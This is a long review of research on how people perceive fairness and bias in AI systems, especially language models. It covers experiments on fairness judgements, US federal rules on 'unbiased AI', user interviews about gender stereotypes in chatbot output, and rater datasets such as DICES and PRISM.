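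Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, at first using a manual version of this test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, gave results for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. A later Anthropic system card has separate sections on political bias and election integrity. Hall suggests adding user ratings and tests by outside organisations.

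### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

The American government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires nonpartisan tools that don't distort answers in favour of an ideology. Under this principle, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

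The first principle is an accuracy criterion. The second differs from all four criteria above because it depends partly on what the developer intended. If a model learned its lean from its training data and nobody intended that, the ban on intentional partisan judgements wouldn't cover the lean, although the general demand for a nonpartisan tool might. Readers see only the answer, so a survey can't establish whether a developer broke the ban.

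The government's budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in a December 2025 memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by its director (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the requirement as in force from that date. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes exemptions, including one for models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administrative work (*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*).

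The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* reports that under the memorandum, companies seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem here because different criteria can give such different results. If a vendor can also choose the test, xAI could report that Grok 4 was even-handed on 96% of mirrored requests and leave out that American readers had placed Grok further left than any other major model.

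## Experiments on what changes a fairness judgement

A survey can show that Republicans see more slant than Democrats in the same answers, but not what would change either group's judgements. Randomised experiments are better suited to finding causes. Researchers assign people to groups at random, change one thing for one group and compare the groups' ratings. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the change is the likely cause.

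Some of the changes tested in these experiments matter under a normative criterion, such as making a system wrongly reject more women than men. Others, such as giving an interviewer a different face, don't affect anything the fairness formulas measure. Only some of the experiments used a language model. The rest used another kind of algorithm or a mock-up whose decisions the researchers had fixed in advance.

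### Getting the preferred result

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) told 929 Germans that they and 40 other people would test an AI system that allocates tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences for each of the four, waited while the others supposedly did the same, and learned whether they had got what they wanted. The AI and the other people were fictional. The researchers randomly chose which two of the four results would be favourable.

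On five-point scales, a favourable result raised ratings of the outcome's fairness by 1.44 points (36% of the scale's range) and ratings of the procedure's fairness by 0.83 points (21%). Participants also gave higher ratings when they thought a task was better suited to a machine than to a person, but only by about 0.1 points for each standard deviation on that question. Their views of the task weren't randomly assigned, and people who like machines in general may give higher ratings throughout.

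Caring about one's own result can be consistent with the criteria. Envy-freeness, for example, depends on whether anyone prefers another person's share, and someone who missed out on a garden plot may well do so. It is harder to justify letting one's own result affect ratings of the procedure. When somebody has to miss out, a refusal is weak evidence that the system weighed the claims badly, and participants knew little about the other people's claims.

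Group parity criteria don't depend on whether a particular person is pleased, so a system that accepts more people could get better ratings than one that treats groups equally. Suppose one system accepts 90% of group A and 70% of group B, while another accepts 50% of each, and the groups are the same size. If results affect ratings as they did in this experiment, the unequal system's average rating for outcome fairness will be 0.43 points higher (0.3 × 1.44). Splitting the ratings by group would still reveal the inequality, because group A would rate the unequal system 0.29 points higher than group B would.

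Participants knew the decisions wouldn't affect them, so people with something at stake might react differently. An earlier experiment by Ruotong Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) also found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, even when it was obviously biased against a demographic group. Neither experiment used a chatbot. For chatbot users, the nearest equivalent of a favourable result might be an answer that agrees with them or helps them do what they wanted, but that is a guess.

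### Decisions by people and by machines

An older experiment tested whether the supposed source of an assessment affects how fair people think it is. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, one at a time, with an estimate of how likely each was to repay. All the estimates came from the same statistical model, which was not a language model, and the researchers had added errors to them. Half the participants read that the estimates came from a credit analyst, and the other half read that they came from a statistical model.

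Four of the five men and four of the five women had repaid their loans. Every participant saw four of these eight people wrongly assessed as likely to default, but the researchers varied which four.

| | Errors spread equally (men / women) | Errors on women only (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and assessed as likely to repay | 2 of 4 / 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 / 0 of 4 |
| Correct assessments | 3 of 5 / 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 / 1 of 5 |

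Both versions are correct for six in ten applicants. The first satisfies equal opportunity and accuracy parity, while the second violates equal opportunity as badly as possible.

Participants rated the model's assessments as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.33). With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the model's assessments would give a lower rating than a random person who saw the analyst's about 59% of the time. Participants rated the two similarly until they saw a mistake.

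Ratings fell after the first mistake. When all the errors were in assessments of women, fairness ratings fell 0.43 standard deviations further for the model than for the analyst. When the errors were spread equally, the difference was not significant. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more than a person for a biased mistake. But the applicants appeared in random order, and participants had seen only about one correct assessment, on average, before the first error. Few could have known by then that every error would involve a woman, so some may have been reacting to that particular error rather than to a pattern.

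In the final ratings, people judged the biased analyst and the unbiased model about equally fair, although the two differ greatly on the formal criteria. After the first error, they rated the biased analyst slightly higher, but this difference was borderline.

Some of the written comments didn't match what participants had seen. Two people called the analyst fair after seeing the analyst predict that none of the five women would repay. Another called the model strongly biased on gender after seeing errors spread equally between men and women. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model and 9% of those about the analyst mentioned unfairness.

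A formula applied to the assessments gives the same result whoever made them. A person might still reasonably want a human to decide, for instance because an analyst can hear an objection and be held accountable for a mistake. But participants learned nothing about appeals or accountability, so they could only have assumed these advantages. The label also affects how people judge language models. In the British money-splitting experiment, people rated even an equal split as less appropriate when a model had made it.

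### Reasons for a decision

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether explanations reduce the preference for human decisions. They asked 4,250 Germans to rate mock-ups of official decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university place. Half saw decisions with an official's signature, and half saw a statement that the decision was fully automated. Ratings ran from 1 to 7 and averaged the answers to two questions, one about the decision and one about how the authority had treated the applicant.

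On average, people rated automated decisions 0.42 points lower. The researchers also varied the reasons given, and the examples here are paraphrased from the daycare letter. The last two columns show how much each type of reason raised ratings across all three cases, compared with giving no reason.

| Type of reason | Example | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The decision follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
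| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | Centres further away might have had a place | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why this result | The chosen centres have no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

(The last two types also included the general rule.)

Reasons specific to the applicant raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones. The gap between the two was almost 0.6 points without any reason and about 0.2 with a specific reason. For the university place, the gap nearly disappeared with a specific reason.

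Esch and colleagues had also varied explanations, but they found strong evidence that explanations had no effect on average. Their participants got no explanation, a short list of the factors considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The researchers had expected the short list to work best, especially after a bad result.

Part of the difference may be that Esch and colleagues explained how the system worked but not why a particular participant had missed out. That can't be the whole reason, because their short list resembled the general rule in the German letters, which did raise ratings. Their participants were also rating their own results, whereas readers of the letters were judging a stranger's case. People may pay less attention to an explanation when they have their own result to think about.

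The formulas don't account for explanations, but other standards do. Informational justice includes giving honest and thorough reasons, and the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation. A specific, true reason can therefore justify rating a decision as fairer. The empty reason raised ratings in both columns, even though it can't justify a higher rating, since an official could add it to any decision, however biased. When a human made the university decision, people rated the empty reason above the general rule and no lower than the specific reasons.

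The experiment couldn't test whether people can tell true reasons from false ones, because the researchers wrote all the reasons. This is a particular problem with language models, which can produce a specific and polite reason for almost any decision. A model's account of its own answer can be wrong, as when chatbots denied that race had influenced their university recommendations.

### The interviewer's apparent race and sex

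In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 Black and white men and women from Britain, Germany and the United States interview for an imaginary customer support job. The interviewer was a lifelike video avatar that spoke replies from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The researchers randomly varied whether the avatar appeared to share the applicant's race, sex, both or neither. After about three minutes of conversation, the avatar gave every applicant the same rejection.

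Applicants whose interviewer appeared to be of another race were more likely to suspect that their ethnicity had affected how the interviewer treated them. Their average on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.19, against 1.82 for applicants with an interviewer of their own race. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are below the midpoint, so the typical applicant did not allege bias. Trust in the interviewer, which applicants rated before the rejection, did not depend on whether the interviewer appeared to be of their race.

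The results for the fairness of the outcome were less expected:

| Interviewer shares the applicant's | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Neither race nor sex | 2.90 |
| Sex only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Race and sex | 2.92 |

If people simply favoured interviewers like themselves, the first row would have the lowest score. Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match makes people look more closely, but they didn't test this explanation. The two main findings had p-values of 0.027 and 0.030, and with so many outcomes in the study, one or both could be due to chance.

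#### Whether applicants got the same treatment

Every applicant received the same rejection, but the interviews varied because the model could greet applicants by name, respond to what they said, ask them to clarify an answer and add follow-up questions. One applicant was surprised by the rejection because the interviewer had praised their answers. Lau and colleagues did not test the model for bias, and they analysed the tone only of what the applicants said.

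Unequal treatment by the model is still an unlikely explanation for the difference in suspected bias. The matched and mismatched groups contained similar numbers of Black and white applicants, so a model that was curt to all Black applicants would have affected both groups about equally. To produce the difference, the model would have had to treat applicants worse when the avatar's apparent race differed from theirs, but the only clue to the avatar's identity in the model's instructions was the interviewer's name. The result is therefore good evidence that the avatar's face affected suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the model treated applicants equally throughout the interview.

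A mismatch could also mean different things to Black and white applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a well-known American experiment from 2004 in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. A Black applicant who knows of such discrimination has some reason to be wary of a white interviewer. But applicants can tell almost nothing from an avatar's face about how the software behind it will treat them. The published comparison combines Black applicants who met a white avatar with white applicants who met a Black one, though the two groups may have differed in how suspicious they were.

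### Noticing bias in training data

In the interview study, people suspected bias that may not have existed. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether people notice bias that researchers have deliberately shown them. Their three experiments, with 769 people, used a prototype that recognises emotions in faces, not a language model. Participants saw examples of the images used to train it. In some versions, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. In others, every face was of the same race.

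According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias. In the third, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to see a problem, often only when the unhappy faces in the training images were Black. Participants did notice bias when the system performed worse for one race, for instance by misclassifying Black people's expressions but not white people's. They then judged the system by its errors and ignored the training images.

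Judging a system by its performance is consistent with accuracy parity, which doesn't consider how developers trained the system. Skewed training images make unequal performance more likely but don't themselves violate accuracy parity. Still, someone who can't recognise the skew may discover the unequal performance only after the system has made mistakes.

People seem to find a statement about training data easier to use than the data itself when they judge fairness. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, went with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. A company could therefore make its system seem fairer by advertising diverse data, whether or not the system performed equally well for everyone.

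Training users is another option, though they may not welcome it. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness* describes an experiment in which advice on writing prompts made people more aware of bias in AI-generated images. Those who got the advice also found the tool more frustrating than those who didn't, and some resented what felt like a reprimand for not being inclusive.

### Acting on biased advice

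Bias can influence people's decisions whether or not they notice it. In a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates with help from simulated language models whose recommendations favoured some races over others. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people who chose without AI selected candidates from each group at equal rates.

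Suppose that every choice is between two equally qualified people, one from group A and one from group B, and that the model always recommends the person from group A. If recruiters follow it 90% of the time, they will select 90% of group A's candidates and 10% of group B's, which would grossly violate demographic parity. 90% was the highest rate observed, so a typical gap would be smaller. Following the advice also doesn't prove that people missed the bias, because some may have noticed it and deferred to the model anyway.

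In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated language model. They secretly prompted the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants divided a city's remaining funds between four services, discussed their choices with the model and then revised them. Participants changed their choices most, on average, when the model opposed their party.

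| Change in share of the funds (percentage points) | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Participants also discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with those who talked to the neutral model. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved members of both parties to the left. It had declined to take a side on 76% of the questions in a political test, so a model can often decline to give opinions and still influence people's views.

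Participants who recognised the model's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who recognised the bias. The model may have been more forceful in conversations with the people who recognised it, which could have hidden any protection that recognising it gave them. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

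In an experiment on economic misconceptions, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly varied what participants were told about the model's bias. A warning that the model was biased against the participant's party weakened the model's influence more than a warning that named no side did. The effect was strong in four topic areas and close to zero in two. But the model was correcting misconceptions, so people who grew suspicious kept more of their errors. The warning changed how people received the model's arguments, whether or not the arguments were slanted. A good test of detection would randomly vary both the model's slant and the warning, then check whether people resist only the slanted answers.

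### Causes, effects and relevance to the criteria

The table gives effects as a share of the full rating scale where the published figures allow it. Comparisons between rows are rough because the studies used different questions and participants. Grammar and tone seemed to influence IBM employees' ratings, but the table leaves them out because the researchers did not vary them separately.

| Cause | What people judged | Effect on judgements | Relevance to normative criteria |
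|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the preferred result | Mock-up | Outcome 36% of the scale fairer, procedure 21% | Can matter for envy-freeness, but not for group parity |
| Specific reasons for the decision | Mock-up | 12% to 20% fairer | Part of informational justice if the reasons are true |
| Empty reasons | Mock-up | 5% to 7% fairer | None |
| Account of how the system works | Mock-up | No average effect | Part of informational justice |
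| Automated decision instead of an official's | Mock-up | 7% less fair | None for the formulas, but arguable for procedural justice |
| "Statistical model" instead of "credit analyst" | Statistical model with planted errors | 0.33 standard deviations less fair | Same as the row above |
| All errors on women | Statistical model with planted errors | No clear penalty for the supposed analyst | Direct, since it violates equal opportunity |
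| Interviewer of another apparent race | Language model, with a fixed rejection | Suspicion of ethnic bias up by 9% of the scale | None if the treatment was the same |
| Interviewer sharing only race or only sex | Language model, with a fixed rejection | Outcome about 7% less fair | None if the treatment was the same |
| Racially skewed training images | Prototype emotion recogniser | Most people saw no bias | Indirect, as a warning of unequal performance |
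| Worse performance for one race | Prototype emotion recogniser | People perceived bias | Direct, since it violates accuracy parity |

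## What users call unfair, and how groups of people differ

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people a definition of fairness or a fixed question to answer. Evidence from interviews and open questions, which let people describe unfairness in their own words, is recent. For *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) searched two large research databases in August 2023 and followed up the references. They found only 15 papers that reported people's direct perceptions of language models and touched on bias, stereotypes, safety or similar concerns.

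### Interviews about gender

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews of about an hour each with 25 ChatGPT users. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. Participants were first asked about bias they had come across themselves, and 23 gave examples, though some were second-hand. ChatGPT had written about a female chief executive's grace and beautiful dress, but about a male one's leadership. It had replaced one participant's androgynous name with women's names. Another participant said that once ChatGPT recognised their non-binary identity, its tone changed and it refused some questions about gender. Others complained that it corrected their slang or favoured widely accepted information over other sources.

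Nobody checked whether these memories were accurate. In the second part of the interview, the researchers showed participants stories that ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, had written in February 2024. Each story was about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person", in a situation such as buying a car or applying for jobs.

| Story about | Non-binary and transgender participants | Women | Men |
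|---|---|---|---|
| A non-binary person | Condescending, reduced the character to a struggle with gender | Too focused on identity | Too focused on identity |
| A woman | Emotional, uncertain, less powerful | Traditional: shy, hesitant, emotional | Mostly fine, with a few stereotyped details |
| A man | Traditional roles, little diversity | Confident, never hesitant | Positive, but traditionally masculine |
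| "A person" | Divided: some liked the neutrality, others felt left out | Vague, and still gendered | Generic, and still gendered |

All three groups made similar observations about the stories about non-binary people. One man, for example, said that a story emphasised being non-binary more than buying the car. But the groups differed in how much this mattered. Some non-binary participants were offended, while most of the women were not, and some women felt unqualified to judge. The men had fewer concerns overall and saw little wrong with the stories about women that the women found stereotyped. Each group had only eight or nine people, so the interviews show what kinds of objection exist but not how common they are.

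Some objections depended on comparing stories. One woman noticed that female characters move towards independence, while male characters have it from the start. For one of the four situations, participants saw all the versions side by side, which made such contrasts easier to spot.

One man proposed a representational criterion: he didn't mind which gender the model gave "a person" in any one story, but thought an unequal distribution across stories might be a sign of bias. In the 40 such stories the researchers had generated, the character was "she" in 22, "he" in 15 and neither in three, which used no pronoun. A coin toss between "she" and "he" would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so these stories are no evidence of a preference for women. But none of the 40 characters was "they", which supports the participants who felt left out.

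The interviews themselves may have caused some of the concern that participants expressed. The interviewers asked whether each story made assumptions about gender and whether it could offend anyone, and participants' trust in language models fell between the start and end of the session. Gaba and colleagues can't tell whether participants had thought more deeply about bias or were giving the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

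Participants also differed in the improvements they suggested. One participant wanted the same outcomes regardless of gender or ethnicity. Others wanted the model to learn from the experiences of gender minorities, or to ask a clarifying question before making assumptions. Uniform outcomes fit the loose counterfactual test, while answers that reflect people's experiences are closer to difference awareness. None of the formal criteria covers when a model should ask the user a question.

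### Fairness among other concerns

Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, asked 12 users to define broad standards such as fairness, privacy and safety in their own words. The researchers then gave them formal definitions and asked what a language model would have to do to meet each standard. The interviews produced 68 specific criteria, including six for fairness: equal access, accessibility, plurality of opinion, data curation, content moderation and "equal output", meaning answers of the same quality for every user. Equal output resembles the loose counterfactual test, and plurality of opinion resembles the balance of views people expect from political answers, but none of the criteria resembled equalised odds.

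In the second part, 379 people rated the importance of 13 broad standards from 1 to 100. Fairness averaged 77, about the same as accountability (77) and performance (76), but below privacy (87), safety (87) and security (86). Sustainability had the lowest average, at 61.

Participants also chose between pairs of specific criteria within each standard. For fairness, Benk and colleagues report the most agreement on equal output, but no pair split more unevenly than about 66% to 34%. Each pair received about 76 judgements, which gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so many of these preferences could be ties. Preferences about transparency were much clearer. In some pairs, more than 80% preferred information about how the company handles their data to other information about the model.

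Benk and colleagues think people judge many standards by data handling because they are more familiar with it. Fairness is also harder for users to check. The researchers say people can check some standards in the documentation and others while using the model, but can't easily check some, such as whether a model presents balanced viewpoints, even afterwards. The importance ratings may not be settled opinions. One interviewee would have chosen explainability and privacy before the discussion, but chose accountability after it.

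Data handling and fairness can overlap. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans whether they would still use a voice chatbot if it inferred traits such as gender and ethnicity from their voice and used them to shape its answers. About 44% said they would avoid it. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%). Men were less hesitant than women, and older people were less hesitant than younger ones.

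The researchers also found a reason for concern when they played eight models matched recordings of women and men saying the same words and had the models choose between pairs of occupations, such as lawyer and legal assistant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the typically male occupation were 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model was given the same words as text, with a man's or woman's name attached, the ratio was 1.3. People who object to a model inferring their gender are asking for something like fairness through unawareness. But the survey question doesn't separate the fear of unequal answers from the wish to keep personal information private.

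#### Fairness and trust

The survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues also measured trust and perceived risk, which helps show what respondents meant by calling chatbots fair. On the five-point scale, the politeness items averaged 3.9 and the other fairness items 3.4. Scores on those other items rose with the belief that chatbots try to help (r = 0.75) and the belief that they are reliable (r = 0.71). They fell with the belief that chatbots discriminate (r = −0.58), and at least as strongly with the belief that they misinform or are unhelpful (r = −0.67). These correlations arise partly because the fairness scale includes questions about accuracy and honest explanations.

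One of the risk questions asked how likely chatbots were to be less helpful to some social groups, which a fairness researcher would treat as discrimination. Surprisingly, people's answers to it correlated with their answers about false information, not with their answers about stereotypes. Users may see unequal quality as another way in which a chatbot is unreliable.

Tolsdorf and colleagues sorted the 123 respondents into three groups by their patterns of answers. The 37 people in the most sceptical group gave low scores for fairness and trust. The odds of being in this group were about a quarter as high for frequent chatbot users as for others, and about five times as high for non-heterosexual people as for heterosexual people. The sample is too small for these figures to be precise. But if people who find chatbots unfair use them less, their opinions will be underrepresented in the ratings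 that companies collect from their own users.

### Complaints that match a criterion and complaints that don't

The table sets the complaints from these studies beside the closest criterion.

| Complaint | Closest criterion | What the criterion leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped characters | Representational criterion | Whether one particular story is acceptable |
| Worse answers for some users | Loose counterfactual test | Answers that are equally bad for everyone |
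| Only one kind of source or opinion | Balance of views | Which opinions deserve a place |
| Condescending tone | Interpersonal justice, which has no formula | How to measure it |
| Refusal to answer | Loose counterfactual test, if refusals are more common for one group | Refusals that affect everyone |
| Correcting a user's slang | Loose counterfactual test, if one group's dialect gets more corrections | The annoyance of unrequested correction |
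| Inferring gender from a voice | Fairness through unawareness | Privacy |
| Storing or sharing data | None | The whole complaint |

The participant who got refusals after revealing a non-binary identity was alleging unequal treatment, which the loose counterfactual test could check. The user whose slang ChatGPT corrected may simply have found the correction rude. A developer who counts both as "bias complaints" will not know whether to look for a disparity or make the model more polite.

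### Two datasets that record who the raters are

Interviews show what people object to, but measuring how far groups disagree requires many ratings of the same texts. Earlier sections described some group differences, including those between native and non-native speakers at IBM and between Republicans and Democrats. Researchers designed two public datasets to reveal more of them.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They discarded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

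Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of company policy. The instructions described "unfair bias" as inciting hatred against a person or group. This is much narrower than what the interviewees complained about, and a polite answer that stereotypes women would probably not count. A "yes" to any question made the overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

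Latino raters agreed with one another most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most when the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular answer. That count is higher for groups that call nearly everything safe, so a difference in leniency might explain the contrast. The groups are also small. With ten people in a group, the margin of error on the share who call a given conversation unsafe is about 31 percentage points. Researchers can therefore measure differences between groups over hundreds of conversations, but not for any single one.

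For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings measure overall quality, so they show whether groups prefer different answers but not whether they find different answers unfair.

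The ranking of the models changed with the participants' location. One model dropped seven places among people in Asia, and another rose seven among people in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of this movement may be due to chance. But preferences differed even when people asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

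Refusals lowered ratings, as did statements that an AI has no personal opinions, though by less. Together with formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. That figure does not include any effect of the raters' backgrounds.

### How much demographics explain

Large datasets of ratings of human-written texts give some idea of how much groups differ. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite workplace emails are and how intimate tweets are. After they converted the offensiveness ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters averaged 0.052 above the overall mean and white raters 0.018 below it, a gap of a little over a quarter of a step on the original five-point scale. The averages for men and women were almost identical.

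Such a gap explains very little of the total variation. Suppose that half the raters are Black and half are white, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. Each group's mean is then 0.035 from the overall mean, and race accounts for

0.035² / 0.3² = 1.4% of the variation

The rest comes from differences between the texts and between people of the same race. Hu and Collier (2024), cited in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), put the share explained by "persona" variables below 10%. Personas can include beliefs and attitudes as well as demographics, so demographics alone may explain even less.

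Other recent work supports this. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for reliable predictors of ratings in two datasets on offensive language and hate speech. No single trait of the raters passed its statistical tests in either dataset, and most of the predictors that did pass were features of the text, such as slurs. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested whether models could predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES. Occhipinti and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a person's demographics were less useful than their ratings of other texts.

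Averages can still hide differences between groups. *Who and What?* also found that the effect of age depended on ideology. Older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. Suppose older liberals and younger conservatives give an average rating of 0.6, while younger liberals and older conservatives give 0.4. If the four groups are equally large, old and young people have the same average, and so do liberals and conservatives. An analysis of one trait at a time would find no difference. Similarly, two groups can give similar average ratings to a thousand texts and disagree sharply about the twenty that are about one of the groups.

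#### Whose ratings models match

Researchers also disagree about whether language models rate texts more like some groups than others. Brown and colleagues compared labels from three models with those of individual raters in four datasets. Across groups, the probability that a model agreed with a rater ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55. The models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets. By far the best predictor of agreement was how much people disagreed among themselves about a text. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

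Occhipinti and colleagues are more worried. They tested 23 open models on three tasks, two of which use the same data as Brown and colleagues, and compared the full spread of ratings instead of single labels. Ratings from instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. The difference in fit between white and Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale. This difference shrank but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for having fewer Black raters per text.

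Both studies found group differences in the same direction for offensiveness and politeness, so their results differ mainly in size. One reason may be that Brown and colleagues combined all non-white raters. On politeness, Black raters averaged 0.028 above the overall mean and Asian raters 0.027 below it, and combining them would hide both differences.

### Models that imitate a group

If a model could predict how members of a group would rate an answer, developers could estimate the views of groups that are hard to recruit. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by telling models to rate texts as, for example, a Black annotator or a woman would. An accurate imitation would shift the model's ratings by as much as the group's actual ratings differ from the average. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned models, on the scale from 0 to 1.

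| Group and task | Group's real difference | Change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black raters, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models imitated white raters closely, but they exaggerated how offensive Black raters would find the comments and produced a difference for women that hardly exists. Even without instructions about identity, the models rated the comments as more offensive than people did, so raising the ratings further moved them away from Black raters' real answers. On this task, a model with no such instructions represented Black raters better than a model told to be a Black rater. Larger models did no better, though the largest one tested had 70 billion parameters, so a leading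 model might do better.

The same instruction helped models that had not been instruction-tuned, and did so for every group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning teaches models a stereotype of how minorities react. They tested judgements of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy in texts written by people. They did not test whether models also exaggerate what minorities would call unfair in a chatbot's answer, but a developer would need to rule that out before replacing real raters with simulated ones.

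### Whose judgement should count

The choice of judge can change the verdict on a large share of answers. In DICES, a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed about 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. Some of the gap may come from the voting rule, because the majority verdict is still "safe" if 45 of the 104 raters think a conversation is unsafe. The experts were also employees who write the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed breaches of company policy that ordinary people wouldn't care about, such as promoting a brand.

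Majority judgement suits a product that the whole public uses, because it counts everyone equally and nobody has to decide who is qualified. But a minority can lose every time. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of Americans choose one model for everyone. When 100 white people chose, the average result for the population was slightly better than when a representative sample of 100 did, but the result for non-white people was worse. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, so any single choice would leave most people preferring another model.

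The people an answer affects may know things that others don't, and they suffer the consequences of a mistake. The participant whose name ChatGPT kept changing could see the problem without any statistics, and the women who felt unqualified to judge stories about non-binary people were deferring to this kind of knowledge. But members of a group also disagree. Some non-binary participants liked the neutral stories about "a person", while others found them offensive. For many answers, it is also unclear who is affected. An answer about abortion or taxes affects nearly everyone, including people who want opposite things from it.

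Experts can measure disparities across thousands of answers, and they know the law, which matters in cases like the synagogue's search for a director. But their expertise gives them no special authority on questions of value, and those who work for the developer have a stake in the result.

Members of an affected group can usually best judge what counts as an insult or a stereotype about them, while experts are best placed to measure how often a model produces one. A majority vote can decide a disputed question of values, but any report of the vote should include each group's results so that people can see who was outvoted.

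This evidence comes from a narrow part of the world. The surveys of chatbot fairness and voice assistants covered only Americans. PRISM is much broader, but its participants were English-speaking online workers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Its only representative samples are from Britain and the United States. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes existing research as largely Western and sets out a survey of Bangladeshi university students about services they use, including ride-sharing apps, beauty filters and AI assistants.

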